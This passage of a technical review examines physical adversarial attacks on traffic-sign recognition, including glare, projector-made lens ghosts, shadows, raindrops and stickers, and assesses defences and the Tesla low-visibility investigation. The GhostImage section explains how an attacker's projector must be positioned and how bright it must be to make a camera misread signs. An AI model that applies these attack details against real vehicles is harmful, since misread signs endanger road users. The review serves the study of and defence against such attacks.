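| YOLOv8 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 43.9 |
| Average | 19.4 | 39.6 | 45.3 |

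The paper's text gives 42.3 as the average for training on both datasets, but the seven scores average 45.3. With a required overlap of just 0.5, the three averages were 34.7, 59.2 and 67.9.

Training on glare images roughly doubled the score, and Gray and colleagues concluded that sun glare noticeably impairs detection. It probably does, but the experiment cannot show by how much, because the team did not report how the LISA-trained detectors performed without glare. The GLARE images also come from different cameras and roads than the LISA images, and detectors often do worse on unfamiliar footage even without glare. The team could have built a control from the 300 videos they discarded from the GLARE cameras, many of which presumably showed signs in ordinary light.

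The gain from training on GLARE may also be overstated. About half the sign types appeared in only one video. To include such types in the test set, the team used the last frames of a sign for testing and the earlier ones for training. The training data could therefore include the same sign in the same glare, filmed moments before the test frame. mAP weights every class equally, so a few rare signs of this kind can raise the average considerably. The LISA-trained detectors did not have this advantage. Their test set was also smaller, because it included only sign types that occur in both datasets, so the first column of the table is not based on quite the same images as the other two.

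*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, raises two further problems. In most GLARE images, the source of the glare is in the sky, not directly on the sign. The resulting veil can still lower the sign's contrast, but saturation and ghosts may not reach the sign. Many images also show several signs but label only one, and which sign is labelled changes between neighbouring frames. A detector that correctly reports an unlabelled sign is penalised, which lowers its score for reasons unrelated to the sun.

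When trained only on LISA, TOOD scored three times as high as YOLOX on the same glare images. The three YOLO detectors, a family common in real-time systems, had the lowest scores. They had started from random weights and the others from weights trained on general photographs, but this does not seem to explain YOLOv8's low score. When the team gave YOLOv8 pretrained weights too, its score after LISA training fell from 15.0 to 12.6.

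YOLOv8, the newest of the seven, dates from January 2023, and there seem to be no published GLARE scores for detectors from 2025 or 2026. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) is more recent but relies on a driving simulator. In one run, the team combined an altered stop sign with what they called severe sun glare, and perception performance collapsed, but it is unclear how much of the collapse was due to the glare. The team also set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into the lens.

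### GhostImage: a picture sent through the lens

Man and colleagues used lens ghosts deliberately. An ordinary ghost has a single colour because the sun or a flashlight acts as a single point of light. A projector sends out many beams of different colours, and the team found that its ghost can contain a small copy of the projected picture. A ghost appears away from its light source, so the projector can stand to one side while the ghost lands on the sign's image. To use a direct image instead, an attacker would have to put the projector in front of the sign, where it would hide the sign.

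The picture in the ghost gets coarser with distance because the beam spreads out and less of it enters the lens. By the team's formula, the number of projector pixels in the ghost falls with the square of the distance, so a pattern 32 pixels wide at one metre should be about 6 pixels wide at five. The team tested patterns 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 pixels wide at one, two, three, four and five metres respectively. The optics would apparently have allowed finer patterns at the longer distances, so the attack may weaken more slowly than their results suggest.

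In the simpler form of the attack, the attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier and projects a shrunken picture of another sign over the real one. Against a classifier that recognised eight LISA signs with 96% accuracy, this produced the intended label in 33% of laboratory trials at one metre, 10% at four metres and none at five. When software added the two pictures together instead, the rate at one metre was 95%, so the projector, the lens and the camera caused most of the failures at that distance.

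For the stronger form, the team modelled that loss and used the classifier's gradients to design patterns that would survive it. In slightly simplified form, the camera records

y = γ · (g + x), with γ = I_env / (I + I_env).

Here x is the sign, g is the light in the ghost, I is the projector's illumination at the camera and I_env is the illumination from the surroundings. The factor γ describes automatic exposure. When the projector shines into the lens, the camera darkens the whole picture. The team estimated that for a 100% success rate, the projector's illumination at the camera must be about 4/3 that of the surroundings. This makes γ equal to 3/7, so the sign appears at 43% of its normal brightness with the ghost on top of it.

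This also explains why the attack fails in daylight. The team placed a camera on the hood of a car near a stop sign and a projector on the kerb four metres away. At noon the surroundings measured 40,000 lux, so the projector would have needed to deliver about 53,000 lux, and the success rate was zero. The rate was 51% at dusk and 42.9% at night. Only misclassifications as the attacker's chosen class counted as successes, so chance errors are an unlikely explanation.

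The 42.9% rate is three sevenths, rounded, and the classifier could mistake a stop sign for any of seven other signs. The paper reports a 100% success rate for three of these targets, including the yield sign. If the outdoor test covered only stop signs, the other four targets must have failed every time at night. The average would then combine three targets that always worked with four that always failed, and an attacker who picked one of the three would succeed every time.

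The experiments also made the attacker's job easier than it would be on a road. The ghost has to cover the sign almost completely, so an attacker would need to track the camera of a moving car. The team cropped the ghost area for the classifier themselves and trained their optical model on the same type of camera. When they used another camera without retraining the model, the success rate for making a nonexistent sign appear fell from 75% at one metre to 12.5% at four metres.

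### Has anyone optimised the sun itself?

*GhostImage* depends on patterns from a projector, so its results provide little evidence about sunlight. Its closest test to a natural ghost was a digital one that used a 1 by 1 pixel pattern, which is a patch of one colour. The patch made a classifier mislabel 50% of a small set of general photographs. But an optimiser set the colour and brightness for each picture, and none of the pictures came from a sign dataset.

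No published experiment seems to have optimised sun glare against a traffic sign classifier, but there is related work. *RFLA* aims reflected sunlight at the object rather than the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies flare from scratched lenses, but it targets distance estimation. It cites an earlier article about cameras in smart devices, *Adversarial lens flares*, so lens flare is not new as a method of attack.

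Such an experiment could be run in software. The optimiser could vary the sun's position, the strength of the veil and the constants r of a particular lens to find combinations that change the label. An attacker could not move the sun, but the search would show which times of day and directions of travel are dangerous for a given camera. Random sun positions would serve as the baseline.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

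Glare is a hazard for human drivers. Gray and colleagues cite a US Department of Transportation report that attributes up to 9,000 crashes a year to it. The main public evidence on glare in automated driving is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. FSD is a camera-based driver-assistance system that a person must supervise.

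According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the investigation opened on 17 October 2024 and covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* states that four crash reports prompted the investigation, which focused on sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of the crashes, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

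On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall, according to its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). The case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, Jalopnik reports in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. By the time of the upgrade, the agency knew of nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and was examining six more, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

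NHTSA is concerned that FSD does not detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or had given no warning until immediately before the crash. In several cases the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated the software meant to detect poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents.

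The investigation was still open in August 2026. NHTSA had sent Tesla further questions on 2 July, with answers due on 12 August. On 6 August NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer some of them, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

The published findings are about vehicles ahead and late warnings, not traffic sign classifiers. They group glare with fog and dust, so they do not show how many of the crashes involved the sun. They also give no crash rate, because the distance these cars drove in poor visibility is unknown and the agency, quoted by Jalopnik, suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. When Land Line counted the 55 documents on the investigation's public page, nearly all were redacted or were requests for redaction, so outsiders cannot yet reconstruct what the cameras recorded in each crash.

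## Defences and how much error they leave

Adversarial training, in which engineers add disturbed images with their correct labels to the training data, is the defence with the most evidence behind it. Other defences clean up the image before classification, give the classifier extra information, or check its answer against older photographs of the same sign. All of these defences leave some errors, and the number found depends heavily on how thoroughly testers search for them.

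### Training on disturbed images

In its full form, adversarial training runs the attack during training. For each training image x with correct label y, a program searches for the most harmful disturbance V it can find, and then adjusts the classifier's weights θ to reduce the loss on the disturbed image:

min_θ E[ max_V L(f_θ(S(x, V)), y) ].

Here S adds the disturbance to the image, f_θ is the classifier, L is its loss, and E is the average over the training images. A successful shadow attack on GTSRB-CNN took 127 queries on average, so the inner search would add well over a hundred evaluations per training image in each pass through the data. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by giving each image a shadow of random position and darkness instead of the worst one.

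Hsiao and colleagues retrained their classifiers on images from their own light attack. Liu and colleagues used AdvRD, their raindrop generator, to add drops to a random half of the training images in each pass.

| Training images | Classifier | Test | Success before | Success after | Accuracy on clean images | Attack run afresh on the retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shadows | LISA-CNN | Simulated shadow, k = 0.43 | 98.3% | 59.1% | 99.63% → 99.56% | Yes |
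| Random shadows | GTSRB-CNN | Simulated shadow, k = 0.43 | 90.5% | 74.4% | 99.00% → 98.91% | Yes |
| Simulated light | LISA, CNN-1 | Simulated light, day | 82% | 21% | Not reported | Probably |
| Simulated light | LISA, CNN-2 | Simulated light, day | 73% | 12% | Not reported | Probably |
| Simulated light | GTSRB, CNN-1 | Simulated light, day | 65% | 18% | Not reported | Probably |
| Simulated light | GTSRB, CNN-2 | Simulated light, day | 61% | 17% | Not reported | Probably |
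| AdvRD drops | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | AdvRD drops | 66.6% | 23.5% | 97.52% → 98.99% | Probably |
| AdvRD drops | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Real water | 59% | 37% | As above | No search involved |
| AdvRD drops | TT-100K, ResNet-18 | AdvRD drops | 72.6% | 18.2% | 98.11% → 99.67% | Probably |
| AdvRD drops | TT-100K, ResNet-18 | Real water | 54% | 27% | As above | No search involved |

The last column matters because an attack image is fitted to one network. If researchers retrain the network and test it on the old images, the attack succeeds less often partly because the images no longer fit. Only Zhong and colleagues state plainly that they attacked the retrained models. Hsiao and colleagues report success "with 120 queries" for each defence, which suggests a new search each time, and the AdvRD attack normally follows the gradients of whichever network it targets. In the real-water study, the water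 landed at random, so there was no search to repeat, but the paper does not state whether the team filmed new videos for the retrained classifiers or reused the old ones. Reusing them would be fair only if the team tested the retrained classifiers on every frame, not just those that had fooled the original network.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Light attacks have the lowest success rates after retraining, but they are not necessarily the easiest to defend against, because the light search stopped after 120 queries. The shadow search could restart up to four times, and its successful attacks on the retrained LISA-CNN took 850 queries on average, up from 91 before retraining. If it had also stopped at 120 queries, it would presumably have failed on many of those signs, and training on random shadows would have looked far more effective.

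The same limit could make the retrained light classifiers look more robust than they are. Retraining may have removed most of the harmful positions, or it may only have made them harder to find within 120 queries. Hsiao and colleagues could find out which by testing all 1,024 possible positions of the circle.

The real-water tests use yet another rule, counting an attack as a success if one frame is misread in five seconds. The classifiers and the choice of test images also differ between studies. The rates before and after retraining can therefore be compared within a row of the table, but not across studies.

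For shadows, the classifier is also trained on random examples, which are mostly typical, but tested against a search for exceptional ones. Suppose retraining cuts the share of harmful triangles on a sign from 5% to 1%. Random shadows would then cause a fifth as many errors, yet an attacker making 300 random guesses would still find a harmful triangle 95% of the time. Retraining may therefore help much more against ordinary shadows than the attack's remaining success rates of 59% and 74% suggest. Zhong and colleagues did not report how the retrained networks handled random shadows, which would have shown whether it does.

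### Simulated drops against real ones

Liu and colleagues' experiment is the only one of the three to include a test of retrained classifiers against the real physical effect. Retraining cut the attack's success rate on GTSRB by about two thirds for simulated drops but by little more than a third for real water. On TT-100K, it cut the rate by three quarters for simulated drops and by half for real water.

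Part of this gap comes from counting any misread frame as a success. The earlier formula for the chance P of at least one error in n independent views gives an error rate per view of

p ≈ −ln(1 − P)/n

when p is small. The unknown n cancels when the rates before and after retraining are compared. By this estimate, retraining cut the error rate per view by nearly half on GTSRB and by about 60% on TT-100K. These are better results than the raw percentages suggest, but still short of the improvement on simulated drops. The generator's drops evidently resemble real ones closely enough to be useful in training, though not closely enough to replace real water in a test.

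Retraining also reduced errors on clean signs, from 1.9% to 0.3% on TT-100K and from 2.5% to 1.0% on GTSRB. Liu and colleagues found this surprising because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did on their general photographs, from 76.1% to 73.4%. A plausible explanation is that sign collections contain many near-identical pictures, so the added drops provide useful variety. Longer training could also have reduced the errors, and the paper doesn't rule this out.

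Training on a different kind of disturbance helps much less. Liu and colleagues also attacked three networks that had been adversarially trained against small pixel changes. On general photographs and without access to gradients, AdvRD fooled these networks 52% to 63% of the time and three ordinary networks 48% to 59% of the time.

In their 2025 study, MohajerAnsari and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers without any shadows in the training data, then tested them on shadowed signs. Accuracy on these signs rose from 56% to 69% for YOLOv5-cls and from 23% to 60% for ViT-small, although the 23% is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 95% to 74% for YOLOv5-cls and from 96% to 68% for ViT-small. For YOLOv5-cls, adversarial training would reduce total errors only if more than about 60% of all signs carried an adversarial shadow, and no road has that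 many.

### Why generic filters fail

Retraining requires access to the classifier. A filter that cleans the image first does not, so filters would be an attractive alternative if they worked. Hsiao and colleagues tested three against their light patches:

- JPEG compression changed the attack's success rate by between −6 and +5 percentage points.
- Resizing the image at random and padding it back to its original size changed the rate by −6 to +4 points.
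- A purifier, a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes, changed it by −4 to +4 points.

In seven of the twelve combinations of filter and classifier, the attack succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it. Such small changes probably mean little, since the success rate of the undefended attack also moved by a percentage point or two for no apparent reason when the team changed the number of queries.

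Researchers developed these filters mainly against faint, noise-like patterns spread over the whole image. JPEG, for example, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely, which can damage an attack made of fine detail. A bright circle 20 pixels across covers several whole blocks and mostly raises their average brightness, which JPEG preserves well. Resizing moves and scales the circle with the sign, so the circle still covers the same digit.

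Filters can even do harm, because the fine detail they remove includes the strokes of the digits. In their August 2026 study, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested several on shadowed GTSRB signs with four networks trained on clean images:

| Filter | Change in accuracy on shadowed signs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | −0.8 to −11.8 |
| Median filter (3 by 3 pixels) | −5.8 to −12.8 |
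| Random resizing and padding | −11.5 to −29.4 |
| Fewer brightness levels | −2.9 to +2.3 |

Random resizing also lowered the two ResNet networks' accuracy on clean signs by about 22 points. Results on LISA were more mixed, and JPEG compression raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on shadowed signs by 7.2 points.

The study also tested histogram equalisation, which spreads brightness values more evenly, and reports several changes of exactly 0.001 percentage points on GTSRB. The standard GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, so the smallest possible change, a single image, is about 0.008 points. The broad finding that these filters do not reliably help agrees with the results for light patches, but the exact figures in this table are not safe to rely on without checking.

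### Repairing the sign

A network can instead learn to repair images of damaged signs. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeSign, in which one network creates training images of signs with many kinds of light patch. A second network learns to reconstruct the clean sign from several views taken as the car moves, giving more weight to the most useful parts of each view. The classifier receives the repaired image and needs no retraining.

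Cao and colleagues tested SafeSign with three recognition models against infrared light, laser beams, shadows and projected patterns. They report an accuracy gain of 54.8%, which they call an average in one place and a maximum in another. The gain is large either way, and the range of attacks is wider than in the retraining studies. The extra views may help less against shadows than against other disturbances, such as a drop on the windscreen. A shadow covers the same part of the sign in every view, so a later picture shows that part larger but no better lit, while a drop covers different parts of the sign as the car moves.

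The obvious defence against raindrops is to remove them from the image before classification, but there seems to be no published test of this on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues trained their generator on photographs from raindrop-removal research, but did not test removal as a defence. Kagde, Choudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Signboard Recognition in Low Quality Night Images*, restored sign images before recognition, but those images were degraded by darkness, noise and blur, not by raindrops.

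The closest evidence comes from fixed traffic cameras. *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (2018) tested whether removing rain from the images helps software separate moving road users from the background. It helped in most of the recordings, including some with drops on the lens. In one recording, the best removal method made the separation 44% worse, and the other methods made it worse still. The paper suggests that removal can do harm when something other than rain or snow has degraded the picture.

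Raindrop removal carries an additional risk for signs, because a network can only fill in a plausible digit where a drop hides the original completely. Replacing a blurred 30 with a sharp 80 would be worse than leaving the blur, since the classifier could then give the wrong answer with high confidence.

### Threshold maps against shadows

Instead of removing the shadow, *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* adds a second picture of the sign in which the shadow hardly shows. The method first makes a threshold map, a black and white image in which a pixel is white if it is brighter than the weighted average of the 3-by-3-pixel area around it:

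b(i, j) = 255 if s(i, j) > T(i, j), and b(i, j) = 0 otherwise.

Here s is the brightness of the pixel and T is the local average, in which nearer pixels count more. If a pale pixel with a value of 200 is next to a black digit with a value of 40, the local average with typical weights is 160, so the pixel is white. A shadow with k = 0.43 lowers the pixel to 86 and the average to about 69. The pixel stays white because, inside the shadow, both values shrink by the same factor.

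The map still shows a false line along the shadow's edge, because a sunlit pale pixel beside the shadow has a value of 200 and a local average of about 172, so it turns white. This thin line should confuse a classifier less than the large dark area it replaces.

The team then built the defence in four steps:

1. They made four versions of the training data, with and without random shadows and with and without small rotations, shifts and shears.
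2. They computed the threshold map of each image.
3. They attached the map to the red, green and blue channels as a fourth channel.
4. They widened the network's first layer to accept four channels and retrained it.

A second version of the defence replaced the threshold map with an edge map, which marks places where the brightness changes sharply. The team expected edge maps to do worse in dark shadows, because a shadow weakens the edges inside it. The table gives the shadow attack's success rates on GTSRB, averaged over five trials:

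| Shadow coefficient k | No defence | Random-shadow training alone | With threshold map | With edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97.4% | 84.1% | 26.2% | 24.6% |
| 0.43 | 90.5% | 71.6% | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| 0.50 | 87.2% | 69.7% | 23.3% | 20.7% |
| 0.70 | 66.7% | 44.7% | 21.4% | 14.5% |

Edge maps and threshold maps each cut the attack success rate at k = 0.43 to less than a third of the rate with random-shadow training, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at about 98%. Edge maps did slightly better than threshold maps at every darkness, although their advantage was smaller in the darkest shadows.

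It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the maps, because the defended networks also trained on four times as many images, including rotated and shifted ones, and the main results do not separate these effects. The right comparison would have been a network trained on the same data without the fourth channel.

The paper also gives misleading figures for the attacker's effort. It lists an average of 126 queries at k = 0.43 for random-shadow training, compared with 355 for threshold maps and 456 for edge maps. But the 126 matches Zhong and colleagues' figure for the undefended network. Successful attacks on their retrained network took an average of 465 queries, so neither map increased the number of queries beyond what random-shadow training had achieved.

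### Did the attacker know about the maps?

The team reran the shadow search on the defended networks, which is a better test than reusing old images. A threshold map has no useful gradient, because a small change in brightness usually leaves every pixel of the map unchanged. Many defences appear strong only because they block attacks that follow gradients, which is called gradient masking. The team acknowledges that its own defence masks gradients. But particle swarm search uses only the networks' scores, so masking alone cannot explain the low success rates.

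But the team did not adapt the search to the defence. An attacker who knew about the maps could try to place the shadow's edge where the false line would complete or cross out part of a digit. A shadow with more corners would give more control over that line. Nine-sided shadows worked better than triangles against the undefended GTSRB-CNN, but the team tested no comparable attack on the defended network. The success rate of about 22% therefore applies to an attacker who can query the defended classifier but does not tailor the shadow to it.

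The paper also claims that the defence withstands several standard pixel-level attacks, but the section meant to support this ends before giving any results. The paper gives a theorem that limits how much a shadow of a given k can change the image. At k = 0.43, lightness can fall by up to 57 units on a scale of 100. The theorem does not guarantee robustness, because a change within that limit could still alter the label. The team described the work as a starting point and judged its robustness insufficient for a task as critical as sign recognition.

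### LAMDA: training with descriptions of signs

The vision-language models in the 2025 study handled shadows well but are large and slow. In an August 2026 study, MohajerAnsari and colleagues try to pass some of that robustness on to an ordinary classifier. Their method, LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment), uses only clean images in training.

Before training, the vision-language model NVILA describes training images from every class in a sentence covering the sign's shape, colours, border and symbols. A text encoder then turns each description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The average of the vectors for class c is its description vector e_c. The encoder also turns the class names, such as "speed limit 50", into vectors.

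During training, a small additional network called an adapter converts the classifier's internal description of an image into a vector t of the same length. The score for each class is

s_c = (t · e_c)/τ,

where the dot product measures how closely the two directions agree and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. If τ were 0.1 and there were only two classes, with agreements of 0.8 and 0.6, the scores would be 8 and 6, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. The alignment loss, L_align, penalises the network when the correct description does not win.

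A second loss, L_proto, uses the class names. Normal training treats every wrong label as equally wrong. L_proto instead gives each class a target that depends on how similar its name is to the correct one, so a 60 limit counts as closer to a 50 limit than "no entry" does. The total loss is

L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto,

where L_CE is the usual classification loss and the team set both λ and μ to 1. After training, they discarded the adapter and the vectors, so the finished classifier is as small and fast as before.

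The idea is plausible because a shadow or a light patch does not change a sign's description, and a control experiment with ResNet-18 supports it. The real descriptions and names raised accuracy on shadowed GTSRB signs by 12.5 points, while irrelevant text lowered it by 6.4. The losses also worked much better together, as L_align alone raised accuracy by only 3.0 points and L_proto alone by 4.9.

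The table gives accuracy on attacked images without and with LAMDA. The stickers come from the attack by Eykholt and colleagues.

| Signs and network | Light patches | Shadows | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 75.8% → 79.4% | 61.4% → 73.9% | 50.4% → 54.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 73.8% → 76.1% | 56.7% → 65.9% | 55.3% → 60.4% |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 75.6% → 76.6% | 71.1% → 74.4% | 66.9% → 69.1% |
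| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 71.1% → 75.4% | 68.1% → 76.3% | 58.9% → 60.8% |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 48.4% → 50.9% | 61.6% → 66.3% | 51.5% → 55.1% |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 42.3% → 55.5% | 58.4% → 64.8% | 56.8% → 64.6% |
| LISA, Swin-T | 40.8% → 52.1% | 60.5% → 65.1% | 53.0% → 55.1% |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 43.3% → 44.7% | 60.2% → 70.3% | 43.6% → 46.5% |

LAMDA was the only one of the ten defences in the study to improve all 24 results. With LAMDA, the networks still misclassified between 24% and 35% of the shadowed signs and about half of the American signs with light patches. Simple filters sometimes did better. For ViT-B/16 on GTSRB, reducing the number of brightness levels raised accuracy on signs with stickers by 9.0 points, while LAMDA raised it by 1.9.

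MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested LAMDA on the same fixed attack images as the undefended networks and never searched for disturbances that would fool a LAMDA-trained network. LAMDA's remaining error rates therefore can't be compared with those for random-shadow training, where the search targeted the retrained network. The researchers left attacks with direct access to the network for future work. They also excluded adversarial training from the comparison because they allowed only clean training images, so the study can't show whether LAMDA is better than adding random shadows to the training images.

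The smaller gains may be due to chance. The team trained 72 networks to compare nine settings on four architectures and two datasets, which is one network per combination. Two networks trained in the same way usually differ a little, so a gain of one or two points from a single pair is weak evidence. Adding the reported gains to the baselines gives a clean accuracy of 99.99% on GTSRB for all four networks, or about one error in 10,000 images. Such a high figure, identical for four quite different networks, needs independent confirmation.

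In the only physical test, the team stuck two printed bars on a 35 mph speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions did so in 12. All 16 cases come from just four photographs of one sign, and the team did not repeat the test with a real shadow or light patch.

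### Checking a sign against its past

A car that knows its location can also check a sign against older photographs of it. In *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, Etim and Szefer propose taking three older photographs of the sign from Google Street View, classifying them along with the current image, and using the majority label. The car could download the photographs before it reaches the sign.

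The test of this defence used five American signs. Simulated shadows made LISA-CNN misclassify the current image of every sign, with a confidence of 78% to 94%. It classified all 15 older photographs correctly, so the vote gave the right answer for all five signs. A version of LISA-CNN retrained on shadows classified only two of the five attack images correctly, even though those images were made to fool the original network and there was no new search for shadows that would fool the retrained one.

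The perfect score follows from the voting rule. When three older photographs agree, they outvote the current image three to one, even if the sign is covered by a shadow or a sticker or the frame is completely black. The car is then effectively using a map of old signs instead of the camera image. The experiment therefore mainly shows that LISA-CNN can classify clear Street View photographs of five signs.

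This becomes a problem when a road authority replaces a sign, for example to raise a limit from 30 mph to 50 mph. The three older photographs still show 30 and outvote the camera. After Street View photographs the road again, the vote is tied at two each, and the new limit wins only after a second new photograph. The older photographs in the study were 8 to 33 months apart, so the car could keep using the old limit for a year or more. The delay is more dangerous if the limit has been lowered. At a road works site, the temporary sign may be gone before Street View photographs it.

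Etim and Szefer acknowledge that signs change and suggest that the car give a warning when the current label disagrees with the older ones or when a new sign has too few past photographs. A warning is safer than silently following the old sign, but it does not show which label is right, since a shadow and a new speed limit would both trigger it.

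## From a single cropped image to a moving car

A misread crop does no harm by itself. Several things stand between it and a wrong action, though not every car has all of them:

- A detector has to find the sign in the full frame.
- A tracker links the boxes from successive frames, so that the software treats them as one sign.
- A vote or similar rule combines the labels from several frames.
- A memory holds the result until the car has passed the sign.
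- A map, a second camera or another sensor may contradict the label.
- A planner turns the label into a speed or a stop, or a display shows it to the driver.

Nearly all the evidence on these steps comes from printed stickers and posters, so applying it to shadows, raindrops and light patches requires reasoning about how each one behaves as the car moves.

### The objection that a classifier is not a detector

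Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised an early objection in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With one method of alteration, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at half a metre, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect. The team also drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windscreen, and the detector rarely mislabelled them. It once labelled a stop sign a sports ball, but only in two frames. They argued that a majority vote over recent frames would remove such brief errors.

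These patterns were easy to defeat, because the team had not optimised them over different distances. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were a harder test. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, although the paper gives no detection rates. The team offered four reasons why a cropped image is a poor substitute for a detector:

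- Cropping closely and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle.
- A crop of 32 by 32 pixels contains so little detail that changing a few pixels can alter the label. YOLO uses at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction.
- A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern shifts about within the box.
- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign.

They claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable. Two months later, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, showed it themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos of stop signs, and when added digitally to new videos, these patterns reliably fooled Faster R-CNN. Two of the three printed versions fooled it only occasionally. The third, which altered the sign most, went undetected in a drive-by video, though poor contrast with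 a tree behind it may have helped. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), posters and stickers made a detector miss a stop sign or report one that was not there. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, but with patterns so bold that a person would probably notice them.

The objection was correct about the original stickers, but patterns designed to fool detectors did succeed. Those patterns needed large, carefully designed changes, and a shadow gives an attacker far less control. Some of the four reasons also matter less for shadows. A shadow's long edges remain visible at distances where fine patterns blur, and the surroundings may help a detector find a speed limit sign but cannot help it distinguish 30 from 80. The points about low resolution and imprecise boxes still apply in full, because the shadow tests also used small, neatly cropped images.

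If a car uses one network to detect signs and another to classify them, a shadow or light patch has to fool only the classifier, as long as the detector still finds the sign. A raindrop or strong glare may hide the sign from the detector, in which case the car gets no label. Running standard detectors on the outdoor shadow video, as Lu and colleagues did with the sticker videos, would be an easy first check.

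### Tracking and braking distance

Trackers are designed to ignore brief errors. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common type that starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and drops it only after R frames without a detection. The recommended settings at 30 frames per second are H = 6 and R = 60. To erase a sign that the car is already tracking, an attack must therefore hide it for two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 27 metres. Even if the attack worked in 98% of frames, independently of one another, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

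Jia and colleagues also got around tracking, using patches that shift the detector's box slightly to one side. This gives the tracker a false direction of movement, and two or three frames are usually enough. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) likewise reports that tracking makes attacks harder without preventing them. Shifting the box requires precise control over the detector's output, which a shadow or a raindrop is unlikely to provide.

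Tracking protects mainly against signs the detector misses. A shadow that makes the classifier read a 25 as a 35 doesn't shift the bounding box, so the tracker follows the sign and passes on the wrong label.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run past it. They filmed stop signs with printed patches at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often detectors found the sign at each distance. They then fed these rates into a driving simulator that included tracking, planning and control. Across five combinations of patch and detector, the patches hid the sign about 45% of the time on average. Yet in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph, none of the patches made the simulated car cross the stop line.

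The patches worked best at long range and often failed closer in, so the car was always tracking the sign before it reached its minimum braking distance. The paper puts this distance at about 15 metres for 30 mph, assuming hard braking at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car would need about 26 metres. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the patches for the distances that affect whether the car stops in time, the share of runs in which it crossed the line rose from zero to about 70% on average.

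A shadow, or a patch of light from a fixed source, stays on the sign throughout this critical stretch of the car's approach, but either may stop fooling the classifier as the sign grows in the image.

A single drop is less of a threat when the car is moving. A sign three metres to the side of the camera's path appears about 4 degrees off centre at 45 metres and 11 degrees at 15 metres. The blur from the 2 mm windscreen drop in the earlier example is only about 6 degrees wide, so the sign would move out from behind it before the car had to brake hard. If drops covered the windscreen, the sign would stay behind them.

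### Why voting helps little against a shadow

A majority vote works well when errors are independent. Suppose a classifier misreads each frame with probability p = 0.3, always giving the same wrong label, and the car takes the majority label from 11 frames. The vote is wrong if at least six frames are wrong:

P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11.

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. The sum is about 0.078, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to about 8%.

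If all 11 frames show the same shadow, the errors are correlated. The same average error rate per frame can then lead to a very different result:

| Invented situation | Frames misread, on average | Votes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame has an independent 30% chance of error | 30% | 7.8% |
| A quarter of signs have a harmful shadow and a 90% error rate per frame; the rest have a 10% rate | 30% | 25.0% |
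| 30% of signs are misread in every frame; the rest in none | 30% | 30.0% |

In the second row, voting removes nearly all the errors on the harmless signs but slightly increases errors on the harmful ones, because the wrong label now has the majority. Voting increases errors on a sign once its error rate exceeds 50%. In the outdoor shadow video, 96% of the frames had the same wrong label.

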